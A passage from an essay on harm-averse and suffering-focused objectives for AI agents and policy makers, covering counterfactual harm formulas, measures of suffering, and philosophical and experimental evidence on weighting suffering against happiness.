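Lost happiness counts as harm in the table. If the designer counts only added suffering, D harms no one, but B and C still tie when C is the baseline.

The baseline always scores zero harm, so an agent that only minimises harm never has a reason to depart from it. If A is established practice and the designer uses that as the baseline, the agent will keep A even though it leaves the most suffering, because switching to B would harm the three people who do well under A.

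### Counterfactual harm

In the table, everyone knows what each policy will do. An agent usually doesn't, so it has to estimate how someone would have fared under the baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, gave a formula for this. They start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. Treatment 1 kills no one who would have lived without it.

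Leaving out background facts such as medical history, their formula for the harm of an action is:

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}

Here a is the action taken, y is the outcome that followed, ā is the default action used as the baseline, and y\* is the outcome that would have followed from the default. U is how well off the person is, judged by her own preferences. For a patient who dies after treatment 2, the sum Σ adds up the utility she would have gained in each way she might have fared without it, weighted by the probability of that outcome given what happened. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so cases in which the default would have been worse don't cancel the harm. Swapping the two utilities gives a matching formula for benefit.

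To judge an action beforehand, the agent averages h over the possible outcomes. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, and treatment 2 has 0.1 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an action's expected utility minus that of the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any increase in expected harm if expected benefit increases by slightly more.

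To make the agent more careful, they subtract harm a second time and call the result the harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λh

λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. At λ = 2, it needs at least three units of benefit to accept each unit of harm, because harm already counts once in U. λ resembles the weight *w* on suffering, but *w* applies to all suffering, whatever its cause, while λ applies only to losses relative to the baseline. A high *w* gives a doctor more reason to fight a disease, whereas a high λ makes her more reluctant to use a dangerous cure.

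The formula covers one person, so applying it to the four people means calculating each person's harm and adding the results. Treating the group as a single person would hide the harm in A, because the group's total rises from 2 to 21. With C as the baseline, A scores 21 − 5λ and B scores 8, so B is the better choice if λ is above 2.6.

Richens and colleagues compare harm aversion with ordinary caution about risk in an investment example. Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The baseline is to leave it alone. Three agents choose as follows:

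- **Agent 1** maximises expected return. It multiplies by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000.
- **Agent 2** maximises expected return minus λ times the variance, a standard measure of risk. It never makes the clever trade, whatever the value of λ. At λ = 0.001 it multiplies by 5, and above about 0.003 it cancels the investment.
- **Agent 3** maximises expected return minus λ times expected harm. It either multiplies the investment or makes the clever trade, and never lowers Alice's expected return.

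Agent 2 passes up a free $10 because its objective penalises the market's ups and downs as if the agent had caused them, and the trade doesn't remove them. Agent 3's objective penalises only losses that Alice wouldn't have had otherwise. But harm aversion alone doesn't make an agent cautious. With these numbers, the twentyfold bet adds about $158 of expected harm and brings in $1,890 more than the trade, so agent 3 still bets at λ = 5 and prefers the trade only when λ is above about 12.

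A more realistic example used a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the baseline. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ = 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small improvements in symptoms came with large increases in harm, so a somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

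### What the theorems show

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful, because treatment 1 is available. They prove three things about such actions:

- An agent that maximises expected harm-penalised utility, with any λ above zero, never takes one.
- If an agent maximises the person's expected utility, some change in the way outcomes depend on actions will make a strictly harmful action one of its best choices.
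- The same is true of any other objective that scores only what the agent did and what happened, even if the agent retrains after the change.

The last two results assume that the person's welfare depends on outcomes as well as on which action the agent picks. The third also needs at least two alternatives to the default.

The result about expected utility is weaker than it looks, because an action with the highest expected utility can be strictly harmful only when another action ties with it exactly, as the two treatments do at 80%. The agent could avoid the problem by breaking ties in favour of less harm. The one-for-one trade between harm and benefit is a more serious worry because it doesn't depend on ties.

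The result about other objectives is more persuasive. In the drug example, an agent that penalises variance picks safer doses at first. If conditions then change so that patients vary a lot when untreated and less at higher doses, the same agent picks a dose that is worse on average and more harmful. The theorem proves that such a change always exists, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

### Objections to counterfactual harm

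Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. A trial of either treatment would show 50% survival without it and 80% with it. These figures fit both a treatment that harms nobody and one that kills 20% of patients, all of whom would have lived without it. To tell the two apart, the agent needs a causal model of how the disease and the treatment work. Richens and colleagues assume that it has one, and note that without one it can still work out an upper limit on the harm. Here that limit is the same for both treatments, so penalising it would not help the agent choose between them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, found that an observer who sees only an AI system's behaviour can similarly put bounds on how much harm the system expects its decisions to cause, but can't work out the exact amount.

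Choosing a baseline is a problem even when all the facts are known. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she fails to benefit him but doesn't seem to harm him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, keeping them does harm him. Richens and colleagues get the right answer in both cases by changing the baseline from "doesn't give" to "gives". They regard the freedom to choose the baseline as an advantage and give no general method for choosing it. But the choice relies on a prior judgement about what Alice owes Bob, so we can't use their formula to determine whether she wronged him.

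Two more of their cases have the same causal structure:

- Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops another thief from taking $2.
- Alice shoots Bob, killing him painlessly, because someone else is about to torture him to death and she can't prevent it in any other way.

Most people would say that Alice harms Bob in the theft but not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues reproduce this judgment by leaving out her effect on the other thief in the theft and including her effect on the torturer in the shooting. They acknowledge that these are different questions about harm. Still, a machine facing a new case would need a way to choose between the questions, and the causal model doesn't provide one.

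Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that comparisons of harm can form a cycle, with A more harmful than B, B more harmful than C, and C more harmful than A. In their invented example, a doctor has three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet made them ill. The six possible outcomes are ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

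| Option | Results |
| --- | --- |
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 stay latent (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multiple-drug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

The doctor switches to a new option if it leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off, so she switches. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off, so she switches again. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would have been better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so weak antibiotics fail the test against no treatment, even though each switch passed it.

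This is a good objection to counting only how many patients are harmed, but it less clearly affects the 2022 formula, which also measures how much worse off each patient is. If the six outcomes are worth 1 to 6 units, strong antibiotics leave up to half of patients 2 units worse off each, and weak antibiotics leave up to five-sixths of them 1 unit worse off each. With a fixed baseline, the harm-penalised utility assigns every option a single number, so the ranking can't be circular. The ranking can still change if the baseline moves with each switch, as it does when a hospital adopts a treatment and then tests the next one against it.

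Sawant and Stensrud prefer a measure they call interventionist harm, which counts a treatment as harmful if its average utility in the population is lower than that of standard care. A randomised trial can measure these averages directly, and they always give a consistent ranking. But this measure rates the two treatments with 80% survival as equal, so it loses the distinction the counterfactual formula was meant to capture. A suffering minimiser would also rate them as equal if the deaths are equally painful.

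### The axiomatic defence

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, answer the charge of incoherence. They apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) to preferences over gambles on the agent's decision together with what would happen under every option, whereas ordinary utility theory considers only gambles on what happens. They prove that such preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when they amount to maximising the expected value of some counterfactual utility.

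On this account, the doctor's three comparisons don't form a circle. Choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment and choosing them over weak antibiotics are separate items in the ranking, because the patient misses different outcomes. If the doctor is choosing among all three options, she can score each against the other two at once, and the scores will always be consistent.

The drawback, which Koch and colleagues acknowledge, is that the ranking of two options may now depend on a third that nobody is going to choose. They also show that pairwise comparisons are guaranteed to avoid circular rankings only if the counterfactual part of the utility makes no difference to which option wins. A hospital that compares treatments two at a time, as most trials do, could therefore still end up with a circular ranking.

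They also discuss a challenge from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who imagine someone forced to choose between a gun with a 1/6 chance of killing him and one with a 1/7 chance. If a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts only half as much as one saved by choosing the other, the more dangerous gun can come out ahead, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to require cash bail. Of the people she releases without bail, 1/6 are rearrested before trial, compared with 1/7 of those released on cash bail. If a person's outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 1/7 of people and causes it for 5/42. A judge might reasonably mind the rearrests she causes more than those she fails to prevent.

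So a preference for avoiding harm can be coherent, and whether it is a good preference depends on the case. Someone who cares only about the amount of suffering has no reason to adopt it, since it can lead an agent to accept more bad outcomes overall so that it causes fewer of them itself. The defence doesn't solve the problem of observation either. Koch and colleagues grant that data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. The harm formula isn't such a sum, because it depends on whether the same patient would have lived under one treatment and died under another.

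### Measuring suffering

An agent that minimises suffering doesn't need to know what would have happened to each individual, but it does need numbers for how bad things are. In the tuberculosis example, the three options tie at an average of 3.5 if the outcomes are worth 1 to 6. Sawant and Stensrud also try two other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order:

| Value of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
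| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Strong antibiotics are best on the second scale and worst on the third, so the agent again needs to know the amounts on each scale as well as how the options rank.

Existing health measures don't provide the information about suffering that this objective needs. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, measures years of life weighted by health. *Pragmatically reframing ethics* objects that it can rate a whole life as worth living even if the person suffers unbearably at some point. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, in its current form relies on people's judgements of conditions they don't have. The WELLBY tracks how satisfied people are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, but someone in pain may still be satisfied with her life overall.

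The paper's preferred method is to ask people to rate their suffering, also from 0 to 10. Multiplying each rating by how long it lasts and adding up the results for everyone would make ten days at 9 equal to ninety days at 1. The paper rejects this trade for extreme suffering, arguing that many small hills may add up to the same climb as one high mountain but won't give anyone altitude sickness. It proposes separate counts of years of suffering at 7 or above and days at 9 or above. The ten days would then count as ten days of extreme suffering and the ninety as none. This keeps information that a single total loses, but someone with a limited budget still has to decide how to trade one count against another.

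Comparing ratings between people is harder, because each person's 10 is the worst suffering they can imagine. In a study the paper cites, people with cluster headaches gave other painful experiences lower ratings, presumably because they knew how bad pain could get. Someone who has never been in severe pain might rate a broken wrist 9, while a cluster headache patient rates the same injury 5. An agent that takes both ratings at face value would treat the first person sooner.

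*Pragmatically reframing ethics* suggests two remedies. Researchers could collect ratings from many people who have each had several painful conditions, and use the overlaps to build a common scale. For example, if most people who have had both kidney stones and a broken wrist rate the stones much higher, that helps to place other people's ratings of either condition on the scale. Researchers could also define 10 as the level at which someone would choose, at that moment, to end her life if she could. But that choice depends on more than pain. A person whose religion forbids suicide might never reach 10, however much she suffers.

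According to the paper, one can also, in principle, compare very different kinds of suffering, such as grief and toothache, by how strongly the sufferer wants to be rid of them. This works best within one person, who can say which of two experiences she would rather end. Comparing two people's suffering raises the original problem again, because there is no shared scale for how strongly people want something.

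Animals can't rate their own suffering, so people have to estimate it from behaviour and physiology. If a limping dog eats less and guards its leg, and a painkiller reverses both, that is fairly good evidence that the leg hurt. It is much weaker evidence of how the dog's pain compares with a person's. Behaviour may be no guide to suffering in an artificial system, since a language model can imitate human complaints without feeling anything. The paper proposes calculating such a system's suffering from a validated model of consciousness, scaled to human experience, but no such model exists yet.

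## Deciding whether suffering should count for more than happiness

An agent with good measures of happiness and suffering still needs to know how to weigh a unit of one against a unit of the other. The council that counts them equally builds the lake, while the one that counts only suffering hires the nurses. Some arguments for prioritising suffering support giving it extra weight but don't settle how much. Others imply that happiness shouldn't count at all.

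### The appeal for help

Popper's argument, which Braus (2024), in *Compassionate Principlism*, uses to revise the usual principles of medical ethics, has two stated premises and seems to need a third (step 3):

1. Suffering makes a direct moral appeal, an appeal for help.
2. There is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway.
3. Calls of this kind take precedence when we decide what to do for others.
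4. So relieving suffering takes precedence over increasing happiness.

Braus illustrates the idea with a choice between feeding a starving man and feeding a fat one. This example can't show that suffering deserves extra weight, because a traditional utilitarian would also feed the starving man, who benefits far more from the meal. Showing that requires a choice between equal amounts of suffering and happiness. Suppose a doctor can either cure the mild headache of someone whose life is otherwise splendid or give an equally large pleasure to someone who is never in pain but whose days are dull. Popper's premises favour curing the headache. Anyone who would rather help the second person probably thinks so because that person's life is going worse, which suggests that part of suffering's moral appeal comes from how badly off sufferers usually are.

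Braus's medical examples are harder to explain away. He expects a cosmetic surgeon who defends her work on moral grounds to point to the depression and body dysmorphia it relieves, and he thinks doctors have a duty to treat the sick but no matching duty to make healthy people healthier. But these examples may only reflect what we expect of doctors, since the manager of a concert hall can justify concerts without claiming that they relieve depression.

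Magnus Vinding strengthens the second premise in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, arguing that failing to create happiness nobody needs is like a crime without a victim. A utilitarian can agree that nothing urgent is missing and still think the happiness would have made the world better, just as an orchard may make a village better even if nobody urgently needs it.

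So the best reply to Popper is to accept the first two premises and reject the third, because urgency determines what to do first, not what is worth more. Much of Popper's conclusion still holds in practice, since there is always more suffering to relieve and an agent that deals with urgent matters first will rarely get to anything else.

### Equal amounts, unequal weight

Braus takes the term "moral asymmetry" from Jamie Mayerfeld and describes the intuition behind it, which is that reducing suffering is of greater moral concern than increasing happiness. The argument is that preventing a given amount of suffering matters more than producing an equal amount of happiness, so the weight on suffering, *w*, should be above 1.

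The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, and the best reply is to ask how we know that the amounts of suffering and happiness are equal. An hour of torture may simply be more intense than an hour of being in love. A traditional utilitarian already counts intensity, so multiplying by *w* as well would count it twice.

We could count an hour of pain and an hour of pleasure as equal in size if the person experiencing them is indifferent between having both and having neither. Giving suffering extra weight then overrides her own judgment. Suppose a hiker gladly accepts 2 units of pain from blisters for 3 units of joy. If suffering is weighted by *w* = 2, her walk is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and an agent using this weight on her behalf would keep her at home.

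A defender of the asymmetry can say that people sometimes misjudge their own lives, or can apply the extra weight only when one person suffers and another gains. The second answer allows the hiker to go, but then it also matters whether the suffering and the happiness belong to the same person.

Weighting happiness and suffering equally also needs a defence. Socrethics, a website on ethics, points out that researchers who average well-being on a linear scale commit themselves to this weighting, usually without saying so. A designer who leaves *w* at 1 because it looks neutral makes the same commitment.

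### Whether one person's pleasure can make up for another's pain

Popper also wrote that pleasure can't outweigh pain, "and especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". Braus attributes the sentence to the philosopher Derek Parfit and gives it Parfit's label, the "Claim about Compensation", but the words are Popper's. One way to spell out the argument is this:

1. A benefit makes up for someone's pain only if she receives it.
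2. When one person suffers so that others can enjoy themselves, the others receive the benefit.
3. So their enjoyment doesn't make up for her pain.
4. If a benefit doesn't make up for someone's pain, it can't justify causing or allowing that pain.
5. So the enjoyment of others can't justify her pain.

Under policy A in the four-person example, none of the 30 units that the three winners gain goes to the fourth person. A traditional utilitarian can accept this and still reject step 4, because saying that the gains outweigh her pain means that the outcome is better overall, which doesn't require her to benefit. Town officials reason the same way when they allow a summer concert knowing that the noise will give one neighbour a mild headache.

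Vinding gives a more extreme case, arguing that if enough pleasure can outweigh any pain, it could be right to torture some beings for the pleasure of others. Citing Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, he says that utilitarians mostly reply that one shouldn't do this in practice or that the case is unrealistic. He answers that their theory still implies it could be right, and that we face a similar trade-off whenever we choose between preventing extreme suffering and creating new happy beings.

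The torture case is a serious problem for traditional utilitarianism, but giving suffering a higher weight doesn't solve it. With *w* = 1,000, a thousand times as many spectators would still justify the torture. The case supports a lexical view or a threshold, and other arguments also support such views. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) sets out one that uses principles about comparing populations to conclude that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering beyond a certain depth.

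The compensation argument also counts against minimising total suffering, because its first premise applies to any benefit, not only pleasure. Suppose an agent can leave one person with 9 units of suffering or three people with 4 units each. A suffering minimiser leaves the one person with 9, because the alternative adds up to 12. But the other three people's relief doesn't reach her any more than their pleasure would. If a benefit has to reach the sufferer to justify her pain, this choice is as unjustified as policy A. So is torturing one person to prevent enough mild headaches, which minimising total suffering also recommends.

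Someone who accepts the argument could stop adding up suffering across people and minimise only the suffering of the person who suffers most. This rule would let three people suffer 4 units each to spare one person more than 4, which seems reasonable. It would also let a million people suffer 8 units each to spare one person 9. If an agent can relieve the same severe pain in either one patient or thirty, but not in all thirty-one, the rule gives no reason to prefer the thirty, since someone is left in that pain either way.

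Another option is to say that suffering adds up because every sufferer makes an appeal for help, so that thirty patients make thirty appeals, while missing pleasures make none. That would allow an agent to add suffering without adding happiness. However, the work is then done by Popper's first argument, and the point about compensation adds nothing to it. (Some philosophers draw the opposite lesson from the separateness of persons and use it as a ground for rights.)

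Vinding sometimes weighs moments of experience separately, even within one person's life. Some moments, he writes, are so bad that the being undergoing them declares that nothing could compensate for them, and calling the whole life satisfying on balance overrides that verdict. But a person can say afterwards that the pain was worth it, and we need a reason to trust her earlier verdict over her later one. If only benefits at the same moment can make up for a pain, it is also hard to justify a trip to the dentist, where a patient accepts pain now to avoid worse pain next month.

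### Happiness as nothing more than relief

The most radical argument leaves nothing to weigh against suffering:

1. No state of mind is better than a completely undisturbed one, without pain, craving or unease.
2. So what we call happiness is good only because it removes or keeps away such disturbances.
3. An objective that counts every disturbance as suffering has already counted this.
4. So happiness should get no separate place in the sum.

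Vinding finds the first premise plausible. He connects it with the Epicurean view that the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, and with the idea that we act to quiet our desires and needs rather than to reach something positive. He also suggests that we believe otherwise because food, friendship and music reduce pain and frustration in so many ways that it is simpler to think of them as good in themselves than to trace each effect.

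Unexpected pleasures are the best evidence against this view. Someone reading comfortably hears a joke and bursts out laughing. She doesn't seem to have lacked anything beforehand, and the laughter seems better than the comfort. A defender can say she must have been slightly bored, but treating every pleasure as proof of an earlier lack means no experience could count against the theory.

Careful introspection hasn't settled whether suffering should count for more than happiness. Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of intense bliss but still concludes that positive pleasure doesn't exist. Other people describe similar states as the best thing in their lives. It is hard to see how either side could show that the other is wrong.

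One can also accept that happiness is good in itself but deny that it can outweigh suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* describes a view on which happiness and suffering are valued on separate scales, an idea it links to the philosopher Clark Wolf. An agent with this view could still use happiness to break ties. It doesn't have to claim that the reader would have been just as well off without the joke, but it needs some other argument for keeping the scales separate.

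### How much happiness people ask for

Psychologists have tested some of these intuitions on people who aren't philosophers. In a small pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody gave a number below 800. When the pleasure instead went to many people for a minute each, all but one said no number of people would be enough.

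Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran larger studies in which people evaluated a world instead of pressing a button. In study 1a, 474 Americans recruited online imagined a world of 1,000 people. In one version, some of these people constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest constantly felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said 75.6% would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. In the other version, everyone switched between the two feelings, and participants said on average that everyone would have to be happy 75.0% of the time. Both answers amount to about three times as much happiness as suffering.

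People asked for practically the same amount of extra happiness whether the pain and the pleasure fell within one life or in different lives. The compensation argument doesn't easily explain this result. If people asked for extra happiness because one person's pleasure can't make up for another's pain, they should have asked for less when the same person felt both.

Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the 3:1 ratio doesn't show that participants gave suffering extra moral weight. Caviola and colleagues therefore ran two more studies. Study 1b (356 people) used a scale from −100 for the worst imaginable suffering to +100 for the best imaginable bliss, and varied whether each group's feelings were mild or extreme. Study 1c (278 people) used mild feelings and told participants that the happiness and suffering were exactly equal in intensity, so an hour of each would feel neutral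 overall to anyone who experienced both. The last column of the table shows the share of happy people above which a traditional utilitarian would call the world good, if a mild feeling counts as 1 unit and an extreme one as 100.

| Study | Happy people | Unhappy people | Share of happy people required, on average | Break-even share at equal weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1b | Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
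| 1b | Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| 1b | Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| 1b | Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| 1c | Mildly happy, equal intensity | Mildly unhappy, equal intensity | 62% | 50% |

Study 1c is the best evidence for an asymmetry. Participants accepted that the feelings were equally intense, yet on average they still wanted 62% of people to be happy, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. When the feelings fell within one life, they wanted happiness 60% of the time. But the most common answer in both versions was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as a traditional utilitarian would. The 62% average could arise even if nobody gave that answer, for example if half the participants answered 51% and the other half 73%.

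The two uneven rows in the table suggest that people weren't applying a fixed weight. When mild happiness had to offset extreme suffering, they asked for less happiness than equal weighting requires, which implies a weight of about 0.05. When extreme happiness had to offset mild suffering, the implied weight is about 160. The two weights would still differ, at 0.9 and 8, if participants thought of "mild" as more like 20 than 1. People evidently noticed how strong the feelings were, but adjusted their answers much less than a fixed weight would require.

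The wording may explain part of the effect. Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the study for the research-review project The Unjournal, reports that the economist Stijn Bruers suggested also asking what percentage of people would have to be *unhappy* to make the world negative overall. If participants again answered 75%, they would just want a clear majority before calling a world either good or bad, and could be weighting happiness and suffering equally.

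Another of Caviola's studies, study 2a, gives some support to that reading. It asked 157 people how a world of a million neutral people would change if one person joined it, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. Adding an extremely happy person received an average rating of 5.06, and adding an extremely unhappy one received 3.08. Their distances from the midpoint, 1.06 and 0.92, did not differ significantly. Caviola and colleagues had expected suffering to count for more. They suggest that people may judge a change to a world differently from the world as a whole.

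### Shocks, money and other people's pain

Other experiments used real pain, although they compared it with money instead of happiness. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, let people choose between different amounts of money and different numbers of painful electric shocks. The person choosing always got the money, while the shocks went either to her or to an anonymous stranger. PsyPost's *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014) gives the sample as 80 pairs of adults. The average prices per shock come from the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*:

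| | Shocks to oneself | Shocks to a stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would give up to prevent a shock | 20p | 40p |
| Would need to be paid to add a shock | 30p | 50p |

People would give up £4 to spare themselves 20 shocks and £8 to spare a stranger the same number. They also wanted 10p more to add a shock than they would give up to prevent one, whoever received it. A suffering minimiser would ignore both differences, because a shock hurts the same whoever receives it and whether or not it was part of the original plan.

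*Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* later replicated the finding that people are more reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain than from their own, but it also found that they give harm to themselves more weight than benefits to others. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online version with imaginary shocks. Participants chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when a stranger would get the shocks, and in 37% when they would get them themselves. They therefore chose more money slightly more often than not, even when a stranger would get the extra shocks.

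*Social redistribution of pain and money* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which people divided pain with no chance to profit from the choice. Each of 47 participants saw a computer's proposal for dividing 24 shocks between themselves and a stranger, and could accept it or move six shocks from one person to the other. On average they left the stranger with 12.16 shocks, almost exactly half, but 15 of the 47 (32%) kept more than half. Twenty-five of the participants also divided money. When sharing a £24 debt, they left the stranger with an average of £12.98, compared with 11.98 shocks in the pain task, and only three took on more than half of the debt.

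The participants' choices fitted a model in which each further shock is worse than the last. Removing six shocks therefore helps a person facing 24 more than a person facing 12, so an agent that cares about both will spread the shocks out. In this model, a stranger's pain had an average weight of 1.17 relative to the participant's own, though the margin of error (0.95 to 1.44) includes 1, which would mean equal weight. The weight for a stranger's money was 0.81.

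This helps the traditional utilitarian answer Popper. If pain gets worse at an increasing rate, it makes sense to help the person in the most pain first, even when happiness counts as much as suffering. But the experiment can't settle whether happiness does count as much, because no participant had to choose between a stranger's pain and a stranger's pleasure. Story and colleagues caution that participants may have taken extra shocks to look generous or tough to the experimenters.

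### Torture compared with killing

A suffering minimiser regards torture as worse than painless killing for any victim, setting aside the fear and grief a death may cause. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, tested whether people agree. They first asked 149 North Americans to compare one person who kills random victims instantly with a shot to the head for fun with another who tortures them for a short time and lets them go. On a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse), the average was 3.00 when the victims were animals and 4.53 when they were humans.

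The result for humans did not replicate well in a second experiment, in which 161 students at the University of Warwick made the same comparison for 11 animals and 11 kinds of people. They judged torture worse than killing for every animal and for seven of the people, including a baby, a child and themselves. For an accountant, a chief executive, a doctor and a teacher, they had no clear preference. They minded killing more when the victim seemed more capable of thinking and planning, and minded torture more when the victim seemed more capable of feeling.

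In the third experiment, 163 students compared pairs of victims, with one group judging only killings and the other only torture. After Myers and colleagues accounted for how much each victim seemed able to feel, whether the victim was human clearly affected judgments of killing but hardly affected judgments of torture. The torture result fits the view that suffering matters equally whatever the species. The killing result suggests that most people care about something besides suffering, because they object more to killing a human even when they don't think the human feels more. The effect was small, though, and the experiment included only one human victim.

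### What people's judgments can show about what is right

A moral view isn't true just because most people hold it, so a designer can't use these numbers to determine what *w* ought to be. If we took weights from the behaviour of Crockett's participants, we would have to count a stranger's pain twice as much as our own. Mill's utilitarian standard counts them equally, and nobody would give it up because of what people charge for electric shocks. Participants may simply have disliked making money from someone else's pain, which is how Story and colleagues explain the weaker effect when nobody could profit.

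Surveys can still test what philosophers say about intuitions. Popper's argument relies on readers agreeing that suffering makes an appeal that happiness doesn't. Study 1a is evidence against the further claim that we all refuse to let happiness offset torture, since the average participant accepted a world where a quarter of the people felt as if they were being tortured. But Caviola and colleagues report that in preliminary studies people asked for more happiness when they had to press a button to create such a world. Some of the resistance to trading pain for pleasure may therefore concern what we are allowed to do to people rather than how good the resulting world is.

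Experiments can also show that an intuition rests on a mistake. In study 3d, Caviola and colleagues described a world of 1,000 people with happiness levels of −100, and a second world with the same people plus another 1,000 at −90. The second world contains nearly twice as much suffering. Of the 482 participants who made this sort of comparison, about half compared unhappy worlds, and they tended to prefer the second, apparently because its average is slightly better. Yet the same people said it is bad to add people whose lives are not worth living, even if they are less unhappy than average, when asked about this in general terms. In another study, only 26% of those asked about unhappy populations worked out that two of them had equal totals.

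It would be unfair to accept the 62% from study 1c as moral evidence and dismiss study 3d as confusion just because we prefer the first result. We need another reason to treat them differently, such as whether people keep a judgment after reflecting on it. Prompting people to reflect made them pay somewhat more attention to totals overall, but nobody has yet tested how reflection affects their judgments about the ratio of happiness to suffering.

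### The evolutionary objection

Even a stable intuition may be unreliable if we would have had it whether or not it was true. Caviola and colleagues suggest an evolutionary explanation for the extra weight people give to suffering, and critics of suffering-focused ethics have turned the same idea into an objection:

1. A deadly injury costs an animal far more offspring than a single mating gains it.
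2. So evolution made us feel and value suffering more strongly than pleasure.
3. Nothing similar limits the pleasures that are possible in principle, and the best of them should be as intense as the worst suffering.
4. So if we knew both extremes, we would weight them equally, and we shouldn't trust our present intuition that suffering matters more.

How intense an experience is and how much it matters are separate questions. If evolution made the pain of injury more intense than the pleasure of mating, the extra pain is real, and a traditional utilitarian has to count it. The objection works only against the further judgment that suffering matters more than equally intense happiness.

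Vinding accepts that the first premise is probably right. Even a very powerful man, who might father an enormous number of children, would have to do so over many occasions, but he could lose everything in a single accident. Vinding has more doubts about the second and third premises. If we act to quiet our desires, evolution could have made the desire to escape injury stronger than the desire for sex without creating any positive pleasures. And if the best possible state is an undisturbed one, it makes little sense to call it as intense as the worst agony.

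Vinding's main reply is that even if pleasure and pain could be equally intense, this wouldn't show that they matter equally morally. He applies this to the most cited version of the argument, a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman about the most pleasure and the most pain that matter could produce per unit of energy. Shulman expects these to be equal "by symmetry", and Vinding asks what justifies this. Energy efficiency is also a poor guide to intensity, since the most efficient pleasure might be a very faint one.

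Vinding also cites Anthony DiGiovanni, another writer on suffering-focused ethics, who reports that suffering still seems more important to him even when he compares it with a clearly more intense pleasure. If his report is accurate, a lack of intense pleasures can't fully explain why suffering seems more important. But such reports come from a few people who already hold this view, and an evolved bias in how we value experiences could produce the same reaction.

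Evolution may also have biased us towards giving happiness and suffering equal weight. Vinding argues that Metzinger's "existence bias" makes us want to believe that the good in life can outweigh the bad, and that it may well be stronger than any evolved bias against equal weighting. He adds that we may put happiness and suffering on one scale out of habit, because we are so used to positive and negative numbers. Both suggestions are plausible, and Vinding thinks one could reasonably argue that we are, overall, more biased towards equal weighting than against it. But he offers no measurements of the biases on either side. Without them, we have little reason to move *w* towards 1 because of the evolutionary objection, or to raise it because of the opposing biases.

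The objection also includes the hopeful prediction that future beings needn't share our evolved imbalance and could have pleasures as strong as our worst pains. Vinding replies that intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete, so it could persist wherever beings compete, however advanced their technology. This reply concerns how much suffering there will be, so a traditional utilitarian who accepts it should worry about the future too.

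## Setting the weight between suffering and happiness

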